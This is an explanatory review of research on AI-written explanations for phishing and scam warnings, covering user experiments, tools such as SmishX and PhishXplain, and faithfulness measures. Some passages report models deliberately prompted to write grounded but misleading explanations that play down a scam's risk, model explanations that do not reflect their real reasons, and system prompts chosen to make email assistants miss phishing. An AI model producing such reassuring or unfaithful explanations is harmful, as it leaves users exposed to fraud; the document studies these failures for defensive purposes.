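# Do AI explanations of security warnings help ordinary users spot threats, and when do they backfire?

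## What are security warnings for, and how do we know whether one has helped?

Phishing is an attempt to obtain data, money or access through a message or website that impersonates someone the victim trusts. Most phishing comes by email; phishing by text message is called smishing. Email providers and browser makers use automatic filters against it, and when a filter's result is uncertain, they often show the user a security warning, a notice that points out a risk and offers a way to avoid it. Until recently, software makers wrote these warnings in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write a new explanation for each suspicious message, and people also paste messages into a chatbot to ask whether they are scams. An explanation aid is any tool that tells a user why something was judged dangerous or safe, whether in a warning, a report or a chat.

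Whether these aids help people without security training depends at least as much on the people as on the AI. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, so their figures for AI accuracy are out of date. Their findings about how people read, trust and ignore warnings should last longer.

### Why doubtful messages reach the user

Filters work largely from past attacks. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* (Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn, 2025) describes the main techniques: lists of known phishing sites, rules that look for suspicious features, and machine learning models trained on earlier phishing. A list cannot stop a site that nobody has reported yet, and according to *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), evasive attacks can stay active for hours or days before anyone detects them. Attackers can also register a lookalike web address and set up its technical credentials so that their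 mail passes the checks on whether a sender is genuine. Microsoft also acknowledges that some legitimate mail, such as payroll alerts and benefits notices, looks exactly like phishing.

A filter can therefore miss a real threat or raise a false alarm about something harmless. Microsoft's filter for business email shows how reducing one error can increase the other. It grades suspected phishing by confidence, from low to very high, and applies the most severe action to the top grade. An organisation that wants fewer misses can choose a stricter setting, which treats high-confidence messages the same way as very high-confidence ones. The next setting adds medium-confidence messages, and the strictest adds low-confidence ones. These settings move the cut-off but do not make the filter any better at telling harmless messages from phishing. Each step raises the chance of false alarms because there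 are harmless messages near the cut-off as well as phishing.

Microsoft quarantines phishing that its filter identifies with high confidence, which keeps it out of the mailbox. Treating every doubtful message that way would block or delete important mail, so Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023) argue that the user has to make the final decision. What seems a better reason to ask her is that she may have information the filter lacks, such as whether she ordered a parcel last week or whether her manager writes like that. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, summarise similar guidelines from a Microsoft team. A warning should interrupt only when the user's involvement is necessary, explain the decision she faces, and appear only if she can realistically make a better-informed choice.

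If designers show warnings only when their software cannot tell whether something is a threat, some of those warnings will be wrong, and a user who obeys all of them will sometimes throw away good mail.

### Two warnings for one email

An active warning interrupts the user and demands a choice. A passive warning, such as a banner above an email, lets her carry on as if it were not there. Browsers use active warnings, while email programs such as Gmail mostly rely on banners, as Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*

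Whether a warning interrupts is separate from whether it explains anything. For example, an experiment by Cau and colleagues included a fake Amazon email with a link to amazonservices.com.cz. A generic warning for it could be the tip that Microsoft's software shows for unfamiliar senders, "You don't often get email from" followed by the address. That tip is as true of a new dentist as it is of the scammer, so the user still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong.

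For the explained version, Cau and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a short text about the link. The text points out the word "amazon" in the address, calls it a trick to make the reader think she is visiting Amazon, and ends by warning that if she logs in, "scammers could take control of your real Amazon account". This is a feature-based explanation because it names the suspicious feature, which the user can check by looking at the address.

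### The steps a warning has to pass

Michael Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model is a standard account of how warnings of all kinds fail, including those on machines and medicines. In the model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who has other things competing for her attention. She must notice the warning, stay with it long enough to take it in, understand both the danger and what to do about it, believe it, and care enough to act. A warning can fail at any of these points.

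Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, used the model to find out where browser warnings lost people. They told sixty participants that they were studying online shopping, had them buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own cards, and then sent them fake messages about the orders. Participants followed the links in 89% of the fake messages that arrived. What happened next depended heavily on the warning:

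| Warning shown | Participants | Entered personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The groups are small, and participants were grouped by the browser they already used, not at random. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the active warnings and the passive one.

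People often missed the passive warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who had started typing by then dismissed it with a keystroke. This happened at least once to six of the ten people in the passive-warning group. Of the 47 people who noticed a warning, 27 understood that it was about giving information to fraudulent websites. One of the others thought there was a lot of security because the goods were cheap and came from abroad.

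Some people didn't believe Internet Explorer's active warning. Half the people shown it thought they had seen it before, probably because the browser used a similar page for much less serious problems. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Paying less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly is called habituation. Nearly everyone who ignored a warning said they did so because they didn't trust it. One person who did trust the warning ignored it because the browser still offered a way through, so the danger "couldn't be that bad".

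An explanation can help only in the middle of this sequence, with understanding and belief. It is no use to someone who was looking at the keyboard and never saw the warning. People also don't always take the steps in order. Only 13 of the 20 Firefox users read a warning to the end, but all 20 left the fake sites. Two Internet Explorer users stayed safe without learning anything. They closed the warning unread, went back to the email and clicked again, and repeated this four or five times before concluding that the website was broken.

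### Clicks, correct answers and signal detection

The simplest measure of a warning is its click-through rate, the share of displayed warnings that users override to continue to the link. Software can record this outside the laboratory. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Users therefore heeded most of these warnings, even though warnings were thought at the time to be widely ignored.

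A low click-through rate is a good result only if the warnings are right. Cau and colleagues therefore attached warnings to one harmless email as well as two phishing emails. They wanted people not to click through on the phishing emails, but counted a *higher* click-through rate on the harmless one as better, since it meant that people had recognized the warning as mistaken. Without a harmless item that carries a warning, researchers cannot distinguish a useful warning from one that merely frightens people.

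Accuracy, the share of all messages that a person judges correctly, takes both errors into account. In the *Email fraud* experiment, participants averaged 68% and nobody got everything right. But accuracy depends on the mix of messages. Cau and colleagues used fourteen emails, two of them phishing, so a participant who trusted every email would have been right about twelve and scored 86% without catching any threats.

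Signal detection theory separates what accuracy runs together. It needs two numbers from each person: H, the share of threats she catches, and F, the share of harmless items she wrongly flags. From these it derives her sensitivity, meaning how well she tells threats from harmless items, and her bias, meaning her general leaning towards suspicion or trust:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

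The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 gives 0, a share of 0.8 gives 0.84, and a share of 0.2 gives −0.84. If someone flags harmless mail as often as phishing, d' is zero, and she tells the two apart no better than chance. A positive c means she leans towards trust, and a negative c means she leans towards suspicion.

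Suppose an office worker catches 60% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Her employer adds the banner "Be careful, this email may be dangerous" to every message. She now catches 80% of the phishing emails but also flags 40% of the harmless ones. Suppose that a different warning, which points to the actual web address behind a link, also helps her catch 80% of the phishing emails, but she still flags only 20% of the harmless ones. The last two columns assume an inbox of 100 emails, ten of them phishing. All the figures are invented.

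| | H | F | d' | c | Phishing caught (of 10) | Harmless mail flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 6 | 18 |
| Banner on everything | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 8 | 36 |
| Warning about the address | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 8 | 18 |

With the banner she catches two more attacks, but her d' is unchanged. Like the filter on its stricter setting, she flags more without getting better at telling what is dangerous from what is safe. A study that counted only the threats she caught would score the two warnings as equally good.

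The banner can still be useful, because a single missed attack can empty a bank account, while a wrongly flagged email may only delay a reply. But Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) point out in *Better Beware* that people who overestimate the threat burden themselves needlessly, which may wear down their willingness and ability to respond over time.

People can be cautious about phishing and still be poor at detecting it. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants judged whether emails were phishing and said what they would do with them. Participants acted cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing left them vulnerable, and their performance differed between judging a message and responding to it. People can also get better at detecting phishing without becoming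 suspicious of every email. When Nicholson, Coventry and Briggs, in *Can we fight social engineering attacks by social means?*, highlighted important details about an email's sender, people detected more phishing and showed no unwanted shift in bias.

We are less certain how far these scores carry over to life outside the experiment. *SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of 45 papers, compares two ways of testing people. Researchers can send simulated attacks to real inboxes, which captures natural behaviour but yields little data per person, or they can ask volunteers to sort a prepared set of emails, typically about forty. Volunteers may be more careful because they know they are being studied, or less careful because nothing is at stake. *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared scores on such a sorting task with logs from participants' home computers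 and found no relation to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses. The 2019 analysis did find that people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files on their home computers. So a gain in d' is good evidence that people judge test emails better, but weaker evidence that they are safer.

### Noticing, obeying and liking

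Later studies often don't distinguish between three possible effects of an explanation aid: a person may come to notice suspicious cues herself, obey the AI, or just like the tool.

In the browser experiment, some people obeyed a warning without noticing the fraud. Of those who heeded a warning and left the fake site, 32% believed that their orders would be cancelled, because they still thought the emails came from Amazon and eBay. When Egelman and colleagues asked 25 participants how the fraudulent links had reached them, only three recognised that someone unconnected with either company had sent the emails. This kind of obedience protects people only when the system detects an attack, and leaves them no better at spotting the attacks it misses.

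Other participants did look for themselves. After seeing the warning, eleven Firefox users went back to the email or examined the web address, and several spotted what was wrong. Four Internet Explorer users also inspected the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, one of them because the address contained Amazon's name. To show that an aid helps people notice threats themselves, an experiment has to test them on messages for which the AI gives no verdict or the wrong one, or at least ask them which cue gave the message away.

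Questionnaires that ask whether a warning was clear, trustworthy or helpful measure how much people liked it. Cau and colleagues found that participants rated warnings written by the model Llama 3.3 as significantly more understandable than warnings written by human experts. Yet people who saw Llama's feature-based warnings clicked through to the phishing links 14.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% for Claude's. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that clearer warnings protect people less. But it does mean that researchers need to measure clicks even when people rate a warning as clear.

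## How does an AI write an explanation, and is the explanation sound?

A text message gives a language model very little information. A note about a held parcel with a shortened link could come from a courier or a thief, and the model often can't tell which from the words alone. To write an explanation that the reader can check, the software first has to collect evidence from outside the message. *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents SmishX, a prototype that does this.

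### From a text message to four sentences

One of their examples claims to come from Netflix. It announces a failed payment, threatens to close the account and asks the reader to log in through a link. SmishX handles such a message in eight steps:

1. A language model picks out the link and the brand name, here "Netflix".
2. Ordinary software follows the link through every redirect to the page where it ends, because scammers often hide the destination behind a shortened link or a chain of other sites.
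3. The software looks up the age of the destination's domain (the site's name, such as netflix.com). A new domain is a bad sign if the site claims to belong to an old and famous company.
4. It downloads the page, and the model summarises the text to work out whose site it is.
5. It takes a screenshot, in which a model that can read images looks for logos and other signs of a brand.
6. It searches Google for the brand and takes the domain of the top result, netflix.com, as the real one.
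7. The model receives the message with all this evidence, works through instructions on what legitimate and malicious messages look like, and writes a detailed report. The instructions ask for the reasons before the verdict.
8. The model shortens the report to at most four sentences in plain words, with a verdict, reasons and advice.

The final text calls the Netflix message "likely a phishing attempt". It gives three reasons: the warning about payment creates urgency, the link doesn't match Netflix's official website, and the spacing and grammar are odd. It advises the reader not to click and to check her account through Netflix's own site or app. The whole process takes about a minute.

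A mismatched link is a much better reason to suspect a message than urgent wording or bad grammar. Real companies also send urgent messages, and scammers can use a chatbot to fix their grammar, but scammers can't easily put a page on a real company's domain, such as netflix.com.

Wang and colleagues tested SmishX on 1,200 messages, about half of them legitimate and the rest phishing or spam. It classified 98.8% correctly and caught all 259 phishing messages. Without the outside evidence, the same model still caught all the phishing but raised more false alarms. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of legitimate messages, up from 1.8%, and correctly classified only 71.4% of the 70 legitimate messages that contained links. A chatbot given only the text of a message may therefore frighten people about genuine delivery notices.

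To study how people respond to AI errors, the researchers needed a phishing message that SmishX would miss, and they wrote one after several attempts. It posed as a cryptocurrency service but named no brand, so SmishX had nothing to search for. It thanked the reader for signing up, which made it look expected, and its link led to a copy of a real site at a similar address. A scammer who knew how SmishX gathers evidence could do the same, so a perfect score on old phishing messages is only weak evidence that SmishX would catch new ones.

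Two of the researchers also checked the short explanations for 180 messages. About 99% contained no false statement, and the two errors occurred because SmishX had failed to follow a redirect. But some true reasons may still be weak evidence. For example, the first reason SmishX gave about a phishing message posing as Instagram was that the link led to a Facebook page. This was true, but Meta owns both Instagram and Facebook, so the link is weaker evidence of fraud than the explanation suggests.

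### Explaining a verdict after the fact

*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* describes PhishXplain, a browser tool that explains a warning after the browser's own protection, such as Google Safe Browsing, flags a website. PhishXplain doesn't decide whether the site is dangerous. It uses a small version of the language model Llama 3.2 that runs on the user's computer, so the user's browsing history doesn't have to go to another company.

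Small models are prone to making things up, so PhishXplain has its small model write very little. The first prompt gives the model the page's code, split into numbered elements, and a table of 26 features that often appear on phishing sites. The model picks out the elements that match a feature. A second prompt, repeated for each feature, has the model fill in the blanks in a ready-made sentence. For example, the sentence about spelling mistakes has blanks for the actual typos. PhishXplain then draws a coloured box around each suspicious element on a screenshot of the page and lists up to four explanations beside it. This takes about five seconds.

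Even with ready-made sentences, an explanation's accuracy depends heavily on the model. In a test on 100 phishing sites, 87% of the features the chosen model named were on the page, compared with 36% for the next smaller version. A model more than twenty times as large reached 90% but needed a minute for each site.

The researchers then ran PhishXplain for a month in early 2025. Google flagged 7,091 phishing sites in that time, and PhishXplain produced a warning for 6,659 of them, or 94%. It found no features to point out on sites whose tricks were all hidden from view. In a sample of 500 sites, the researchers judged 1,316 of the 1,368 features PhishXplain named to be correct, or 96%.

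All of these were phishing sites, so the 96% doesn't apply to harmless sites that Google flags by mistake. PhishXplain prompts the model to list a page's suspicious features, not to judge whether the page is suspicious. An honest shop's website may have typos and a form asking for personal details, so PhishXplain could probably draw a box around something there too.

PhishXplain generates its own reasons for a verdict that Google has already reached, so its explanations don't give Google's actual reason. A site may be on a blocklist because somebody reported its address, which is all that most blocklists require.

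### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

*MARS* (2026), a paper on malware analysis, calls an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects the process behind the verdict. PhishXplain's explanations are mostly true but not faithful to Google's decision. Explanations can also be unfaithful when a single model supplies both the verdict and the reasons. *MARS* notes earlier experiments in which models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer is unlikely to come from real introspection. Asking for the reasons before the verdict, as SmishX does, may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from them.

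Often it won't matter to the user whether an explanation gives the model's real reason. If the link doesn't lead to Netflix, she has a good reason to stay away, whether the model relied on the link or on the grammar. It matters more when she uses the explanations to decide how far to trust the AI. Suppose a model marks every message that mentions her bank as safe, but attributes each verdict to the message's calm tone and good spelling. She couldn't tell from these explanations that a scammer could get a message past the model just by naming her bank.

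Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, tried to measure how well models' reasons match their decisions. They hid words in an email and recorded how the probability of the model's verdict changed. The contribution of a word *j* is

φ(j) = average of [P(S with j) − P(S)]

where S is a random selection of the other words and P is the probability of the verdict when the model sees only those words. They calculated a second set of contributions for the explanation, and compared the two sets using cosine similarity. The result is 1 if the same words matter in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the two sets have little in common. For example, if "account", "urgent" and "survey" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the verdict but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation, the score is 0.38.

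One study tested three small models on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails. Two Llama models scored about 0.96 on the phishing emails but recognised only eight and six of them, respectively. The third model, Wizard, scored 0.12 and recognised sixteen. One phishing email was a fake security survey that claimed to be from Chase Bank. The older Llama model called it legitimate, explained that the subject line and the sender's name showed it came from Chase, and scored 0.99. Wizard detected that the sender's address wasn't Chase's, and scored 0.29.

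So an explanation can match a model's decision almost perfectly even when the decision is wrong. Little else follows from 40 emails and such small, old models. The Llama models called most emails legitimate regardless of content, which may have made it easier for their explanations to match their decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* also questions whether existing tests of faithfulness suit language models, partly because a model can explain the same input differently each time.

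*MARS* avoids part of the problem by calculating the verdict from the reasons. The language model generates a list of claims about a suspicious program, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule outside the model turns them into a score. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the listed claims produced the score. The claims can still be false, and the model may generate different ones on another run.

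### Quoting the evidence and playing down the risk

An explanation can also quote a message accurately and still mislead the reader. An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, produced such explanations on purpose. They took messages that a scam detector had correctly flagged, extracted the words that had most influenced the detector, and had GPT-5.2 write explanations that cited those words. Some explained the danger, while others played it down.

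One message said that the reader's bank account was suspended and that she must update her details immediately to avoid a lock. The sound explanation described the urgency and the request for verification as common phishing tactics. The misleading one mentioned the same suspension and request, but said the message "may reflect a routine banking security procedure".

Twenty-eight people rated explanations of both kinds from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind they were reading. These are the average ratings for explanations that cited the detector's words in a plain style:

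| Explanation | Helpful | Refers to evidence in the message | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk | 4.27 | 3.89 | 3.92 |
| Plays down the risk | 3.00 | 3.66 | 3.14 |

People found the misleading explanations clearly less helpful, but rated them almost as high for evidence. The small drop in the evidence rating was not statistically significant, but the study had too few people to rule out a real difference. An and colleagues also had two AI models rate the explanations, and found a wider gap between the two ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the misleading explanations 4.50 for evidence and 1.50 for helpfulness.

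The human ratings may be too reassuring. The raters had to judge how well each explanation helped a user understand "why the message is risky", which told them it was risky. Someone with a real message from her bank gets no such hint. Because An and colleagues asked for misleading explanations, their experiment doesn't show how often a real system would write one. But the usual checks could miss one if it did. Banks do sometimes suspend accounts and ask customers to confirm their details, so a check for false statements, like the one on SmishX, might find nothing wrong with an explanation that says so.

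### Right to warn, wrong about the problem

Many scams unfold over a conversation, and the AI has to speak up before the victim pays. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether models warn in time and, separately, whether they identify what is wrong. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, 240 of them scams. Each scam had one of four faults:

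- The contact was not who they claimed to be, or had no authority to act for the landlord or company.
- The contact had no control over that particular property.
- There was not enough independent evidence to trust the offer.
- Everything else was in order, but the money or documents would go through an unauthorised channel.

The models read each conversation in up to five stages. At each stage they chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the part they thought had failed. Xu and colleagues counted anything other than "continue" as an intervention. They ran the test in July 2026:

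| Model | Intervened in a scam (of 240) | Also named the right fault (of 240) | Intervened in a legitimate conversation (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 195 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 82 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 107 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 28 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of Claude's interventions came before the scammer made the harmful request. But Claude named the wrong problem in 36 of them, and in 35 of those the contact had no control over the property. A wrong explanation can undo the benefit of the warning. Suppose a genuine letting agent advertises a flat he has nothing to do with, and the AI tells the renter that the payment page looks unofficial. She may insist on paying another way and still lose her deposit.

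The models' diagnoses could also contradict their advice. When GPT-4o read the legitimate conversations in full instead of in stages, it advised the renter to continue in all 60, yet named a fault in every one.

The conversations were invented, and the scammers followed a script and didn't react to the AI. Real scammers would probably change their story after a warning. The models also had to choose faults from a fixed list. Those choices are easier to score than free text, but they may not match what a chatbot would write.

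### How accurate are the models now?

SmishX's 98.8% is out of date because it comes from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Cau and colleagues used to write warnings, is also out of date.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most encouraging of the recent results, intervening in 96% of the scams and raising one false alarm in 60 legitimate conversations. For websites, *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested models on 19,131 phishing sites from 2024 and 243 legitimate ones. GPT-4.1 caught 93.9% of the phishing sites, wrongly flagged 2.9% of the legitimate ones, and was uncertain about another 22%. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90.5% of the phishing sites and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the legitimate ones.

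Two papers from 2026 report much lower figures. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared a specialised decision model, Jev 1.13, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick on 1,500 emails. Jev did best, with 79.7% correct. It caught 98% of the phishing emails but flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones. However, the models saw only the sender, the subject line and details such as the length and the number of spelling mistakes, not the text of the emails, so the scores mostly reflect how little that information reveals.

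*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to what people paste into a chatbot, including posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether something is a scam. The best models, older ones such as OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.1, correctly classified only about 65% of items as "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". The human labellers had marked 802 of the 2,742 items uncertain because even an expert couldn't decide without more information, such as the sender's address or where a link led.

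A better model will not fully solve that problem, because no model can identify the sender when a user pastes in only the words of a message. It can prompt the user for the sender, look up the link as SmishX does, or report that it doesn't have enough information.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they probably understate what the best chatbots can now detect. Accuracy also depends on how a company sets up its assistant. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI email assistants missed more than 97% of phishing when given instructions chosen to make them fail.

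A model's explanations may look much the same whether its verdict is right or wrong. Ji and Kim used Gemini to sort the explanations for wrong verdicts. GPT-4.1 had flagged seven legitimate sites as phishing, and all seven explanations cited a request for data, a mismatch in the content and a suspicious address, which could also be the reasons for a correct warning. For 100 phishing sites it had labelled harmless, every explanation cited a lack of phishing signs, and 63 also cited something that made the site look trustworthy. A user can't spot such mistakes from the kind of reason the AI gives, so she has to check whether the address really is wrong.

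## Do explanations make people heed a warning?

An explanation gives users something to check, but they may not check it, and a warning without one might have stopped them anyway. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to show some people a warning with reasons and others a warning without them, then compare how many in each group still open the link. Few experiments do this, and two large ones had conflicting results.

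### An explained warning against a plain one

In *Enhancing Phishing Defenses*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 900 people, varying whether the warning gave an explanation and whether it appeared before or after the user opened the email. People went on to the phishing link after 20.8% of the generic warnings and 11.8% of those with explanations. If explanations made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred (p = .032). These figures come from Cau and colleagues, two of whom worked on both experiments. They also report that the explanations reduced clicks when the warning came after people had opened the email.

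So for every 100 warnings shown, people turned back 79 times with the generic version and 88 times with the explained version. That is a useful gain, but most of the protection came from having a warning at all.

Experts wrote these explanations by hand. *Explaining Phishing Attacks* (Greco, Desolda and Esposito, 2023) describes how the group builds each one, first naming a suspicious feature, then explaining the danger, and finally stating what could happen if the attack succeeds. The explanation appears in a window over the email program, with a visible "Back to Safety" button. The link to the suspicious site appears only after the user clicks "Show details". The window interrupts the user and makes it slightly awkward to go on, which gives her some reason to read it.

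Warnings also worked better when they appeared after people had read the email rather than before. This may be because people could then compare the explanation with the message they had just read.

### Banners in a real company

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested warnings on people doing their jobs. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The emails asked them, for example, to check their company password or open a parcel delivery note. Employees knew the company sometimes ran such tests, but not that they were part of a study.

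The company assigned employees at random to see no warning, a short warning or a detailed one. Both warnings were passive banners that looked like the ones Outlook normally shows. The short one told the reader to be careful because the email looked suspicious. The detailed one added a list of reasons, such as a link that led somewhere other than the address on display. Each group received about 39,300 of the emails:

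| Warning | Clicks | Share of emails clicked | Gave a password or ran a malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

The short banner prevented almost two thirds of the clicks. The detailed banner did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, its reasons prevented only about one more click for every 285 emails.

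All the warnings in this comparison were right, so the study doesn't show how often the same banners would have made employees ignore genuine mail, or whether a list of reasons would have helped them recognise a mistaken warning.

### Why the results might differ

The two studies calculate click rates differently. In the laboratory, the warning window appeared after people had clicked a link, so the click-through rate covers only people who had already tried to open it. The company showed its banner before anyone clicked and counted clicks as a share of all emails sent. This difference can't fully explain the gap between the results, because the relative reductions also differ. Explanations cut clicks by 43% in the experiment and by about 10% in the company.

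A more likely reason is that people read the window and skipped the banner. A longer banner could persuade few people, because some employees react as soon as they see a banner and others ignore it altogether. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, had tried to solve this problem by moving the warning close to the suspicious link. According to Cau and colleagues, the windows in the 2025 experiment did significantly better than the warnings Petelka and colleagues had proposed. But both the window and the explanation differed in that comparison, so it can't show which of them helped.

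Warnings that interrupt people aren't always more effective. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) compared several measures against simulated phishing in hospitals. Phishing warnings inside the email were among the most effective, while active warning pages had mixed but promising effects. Tagging all outside mail as "[EXTERNAL]", which many organisations do, had no effect or an inconsistent one.

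People may also behave differently when nothing is at stake. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested a security cue both in role-play and by sending test phishing to real inboxes. In the real test, 37.2% of the 86 people who opened the email with the cue clicked, against 48.9% of the 94 who opened it without the cue. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The cue had less effect than in the role-play, but the company's banners worked very well on real employees, so warnings aren't always less effective in real use.

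The true benefit could be much smaller than nine points, since the estimate comes from one experiment with a p-value of .032. Until someone varies both the interruption and the explanation in the same workplace, the best interpretation is that explanations help somewhat when people have to look at them, but add little to a banner.

### Can a language model replace the expert?

Nobody can write an explanation by hand for every suspicious email, so Cau and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations protect people as well as an expert's. They compared five groups of 150 people. One group saw warnings with the expert-written explanations from the 2025 experiment. Each of the other four saw explanations written by either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3, in either a feature-based or a counterfactual version.

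A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the AI to judge the email safe. For the fake Amazon link, amazonservices.com.cz, Llama's explanation was that the email could have been safe "if the '.com' was at the end of the address". This is easy to understand but a poor rule to learn, because scammers can also register addresses that end in .com.

The researchers told participants that they were testing the design of a new email program. Each participant played Alice, an office worker new to the program, and had to read her messages and try the links. A warning appeared when they clicked the link in either of the two phishing emails or in one genuine email from Facebook. The researchers revealed the real purpose only at the end, because any mention of security would have put people on their guard.

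This cover story kept participants busy with another task, as people usually are when they encounter phishing. But it also gave them a reason to click, and the account at risk belonged to a fictional woman, so participants could not lose money by continuing or miss anything important by turning back.

On the phishing emails, Claude's feature-based texts had the lowest click-through rate of the five groups (16 clicks in 214 warnings) and Llama's had the highest (31 in 212), a difference of only 15 clicks. Cau and colleagues describe the overall difference between the three feature-based groups (Claude, Llama and the experts) as significant, at p = .05. But their test statistic gives p = .053, just above the usual threshold for significance, and no two groups differed significantly when compared directly.

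They conclude that replacing experts with Claude "does not degrade user protection". The result is encouraging, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally good. To show that, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss of protection is acceptable, then rule out a loss that large. With about 210 warnings in each group and click-through rates near 10%, the margin of error on a difference is almost six percentage points. Explanations had improved protection by only nine points, so a model's text could lose half of that improvement without the experiment detecting it. This matters less for Claude, whose click-through rate was lower than the experts', than for Llama, whose rate was higher.

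The comparison is also weak because Cau and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between AI and expert texts. They reused the group that read the expert texts in the earlier experiment, then recruited the other 600 people later and assigned them at random among the AI texts. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, such as how much people had recently heard about scams.

Cau and colleagues also didn't show any group a warning without an explanation, because earlier work, mainly the 2025 experiment, had already found such warnings inferior. So their study can't show that an AI explanation is better than none. If the nine-point gain was a fluke, the similar click-through rates could also mean that all five explanations were equally useless.

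The researchers also screened the AI texts, which wouldn't happen with everyday warnings. They tried 13 models and rejected some for vague or false explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, wrote that an address looked like Amazon's but that ".com" is typically found in "other types of companies". Two researchers then read the texts to make sure that participants saw no such mistakes. The study therefore tested good AI explanations, and is weaker evidence of how people would respond to unchecked ones.

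### Clear texts and familiar warnings

People understandably found Llama's texts clearer than the experts', which said that the "top-level domain" was "in an abnormal position". But the clearer texts didn't protect them better. Claude's feature-based texts scored as easier to read than Llama's on standard readability formulas, which count things like long words.

It seems to matter more whether people understand what to do. In each group, between 71% and 78% took the warning to mean they should not continue. Most of the others thought it meant they should be careful while continuing. People who understood it as "don't continue" had 78% lower odds of going on to the link. However, participants reported what they thought the warning meant after making their choice, and those who had already clicked might have preferred to remember it as milder.

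By contrast, people were more likely to click through warnings that seemed familiar. Each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale was associated with 2.2 times the odds of clicking through, which would raise a 10% chance to about 20%. Cau and colleagues attribute this to habituation.

Cau and colleagues' evidence for that is indirect. The window was made for research, so few participants can have seen it before the study, and they rated its familiarity after deciding whether to click. The association was also significant mainly in the counterfactual groups. The researchers ran many such analyses on different parts of the data, so some results were probably significant by chance.

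### When the warning is wrong

The warning on the genuine Facebook email was a false alarm, so a low click-through rate is bad here because people who turn back lose a message they may need. The words "protect your account" in the email linked to a long facebook.com address, and the explanations treated this mismatch as suspicious, although honest companies often put links behind ordinary words. Some of the explanations printed the full address, so a careful reader could have seen that it really was Facebook's.

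Very few people overruled the warning. The table combines the results for Claude's and Llama's texts. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and match them exactly.

| Explanation | Went on to a phishing link | Went on to the genuine link |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.0% (47 of 426 warnings) | 14.1% (27 of 192) |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% (52 of 432) | 10.0% (19 of 190) |

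People obeyed the mistaken warning about as often as the correct ones. If we count turning back as flagging an email, the sensitivity measure d' is 0.15 for feature-based explanations and −0.11 for counterfactual ones, both close to zero. The explanations may have helped stop people, but there is no sign that they helped people tell a correct warning from a mistaken one. This result is based on a single genuine email, and Alice had no real need to reach Facebook, so someone worried about her own account might have looked harder.

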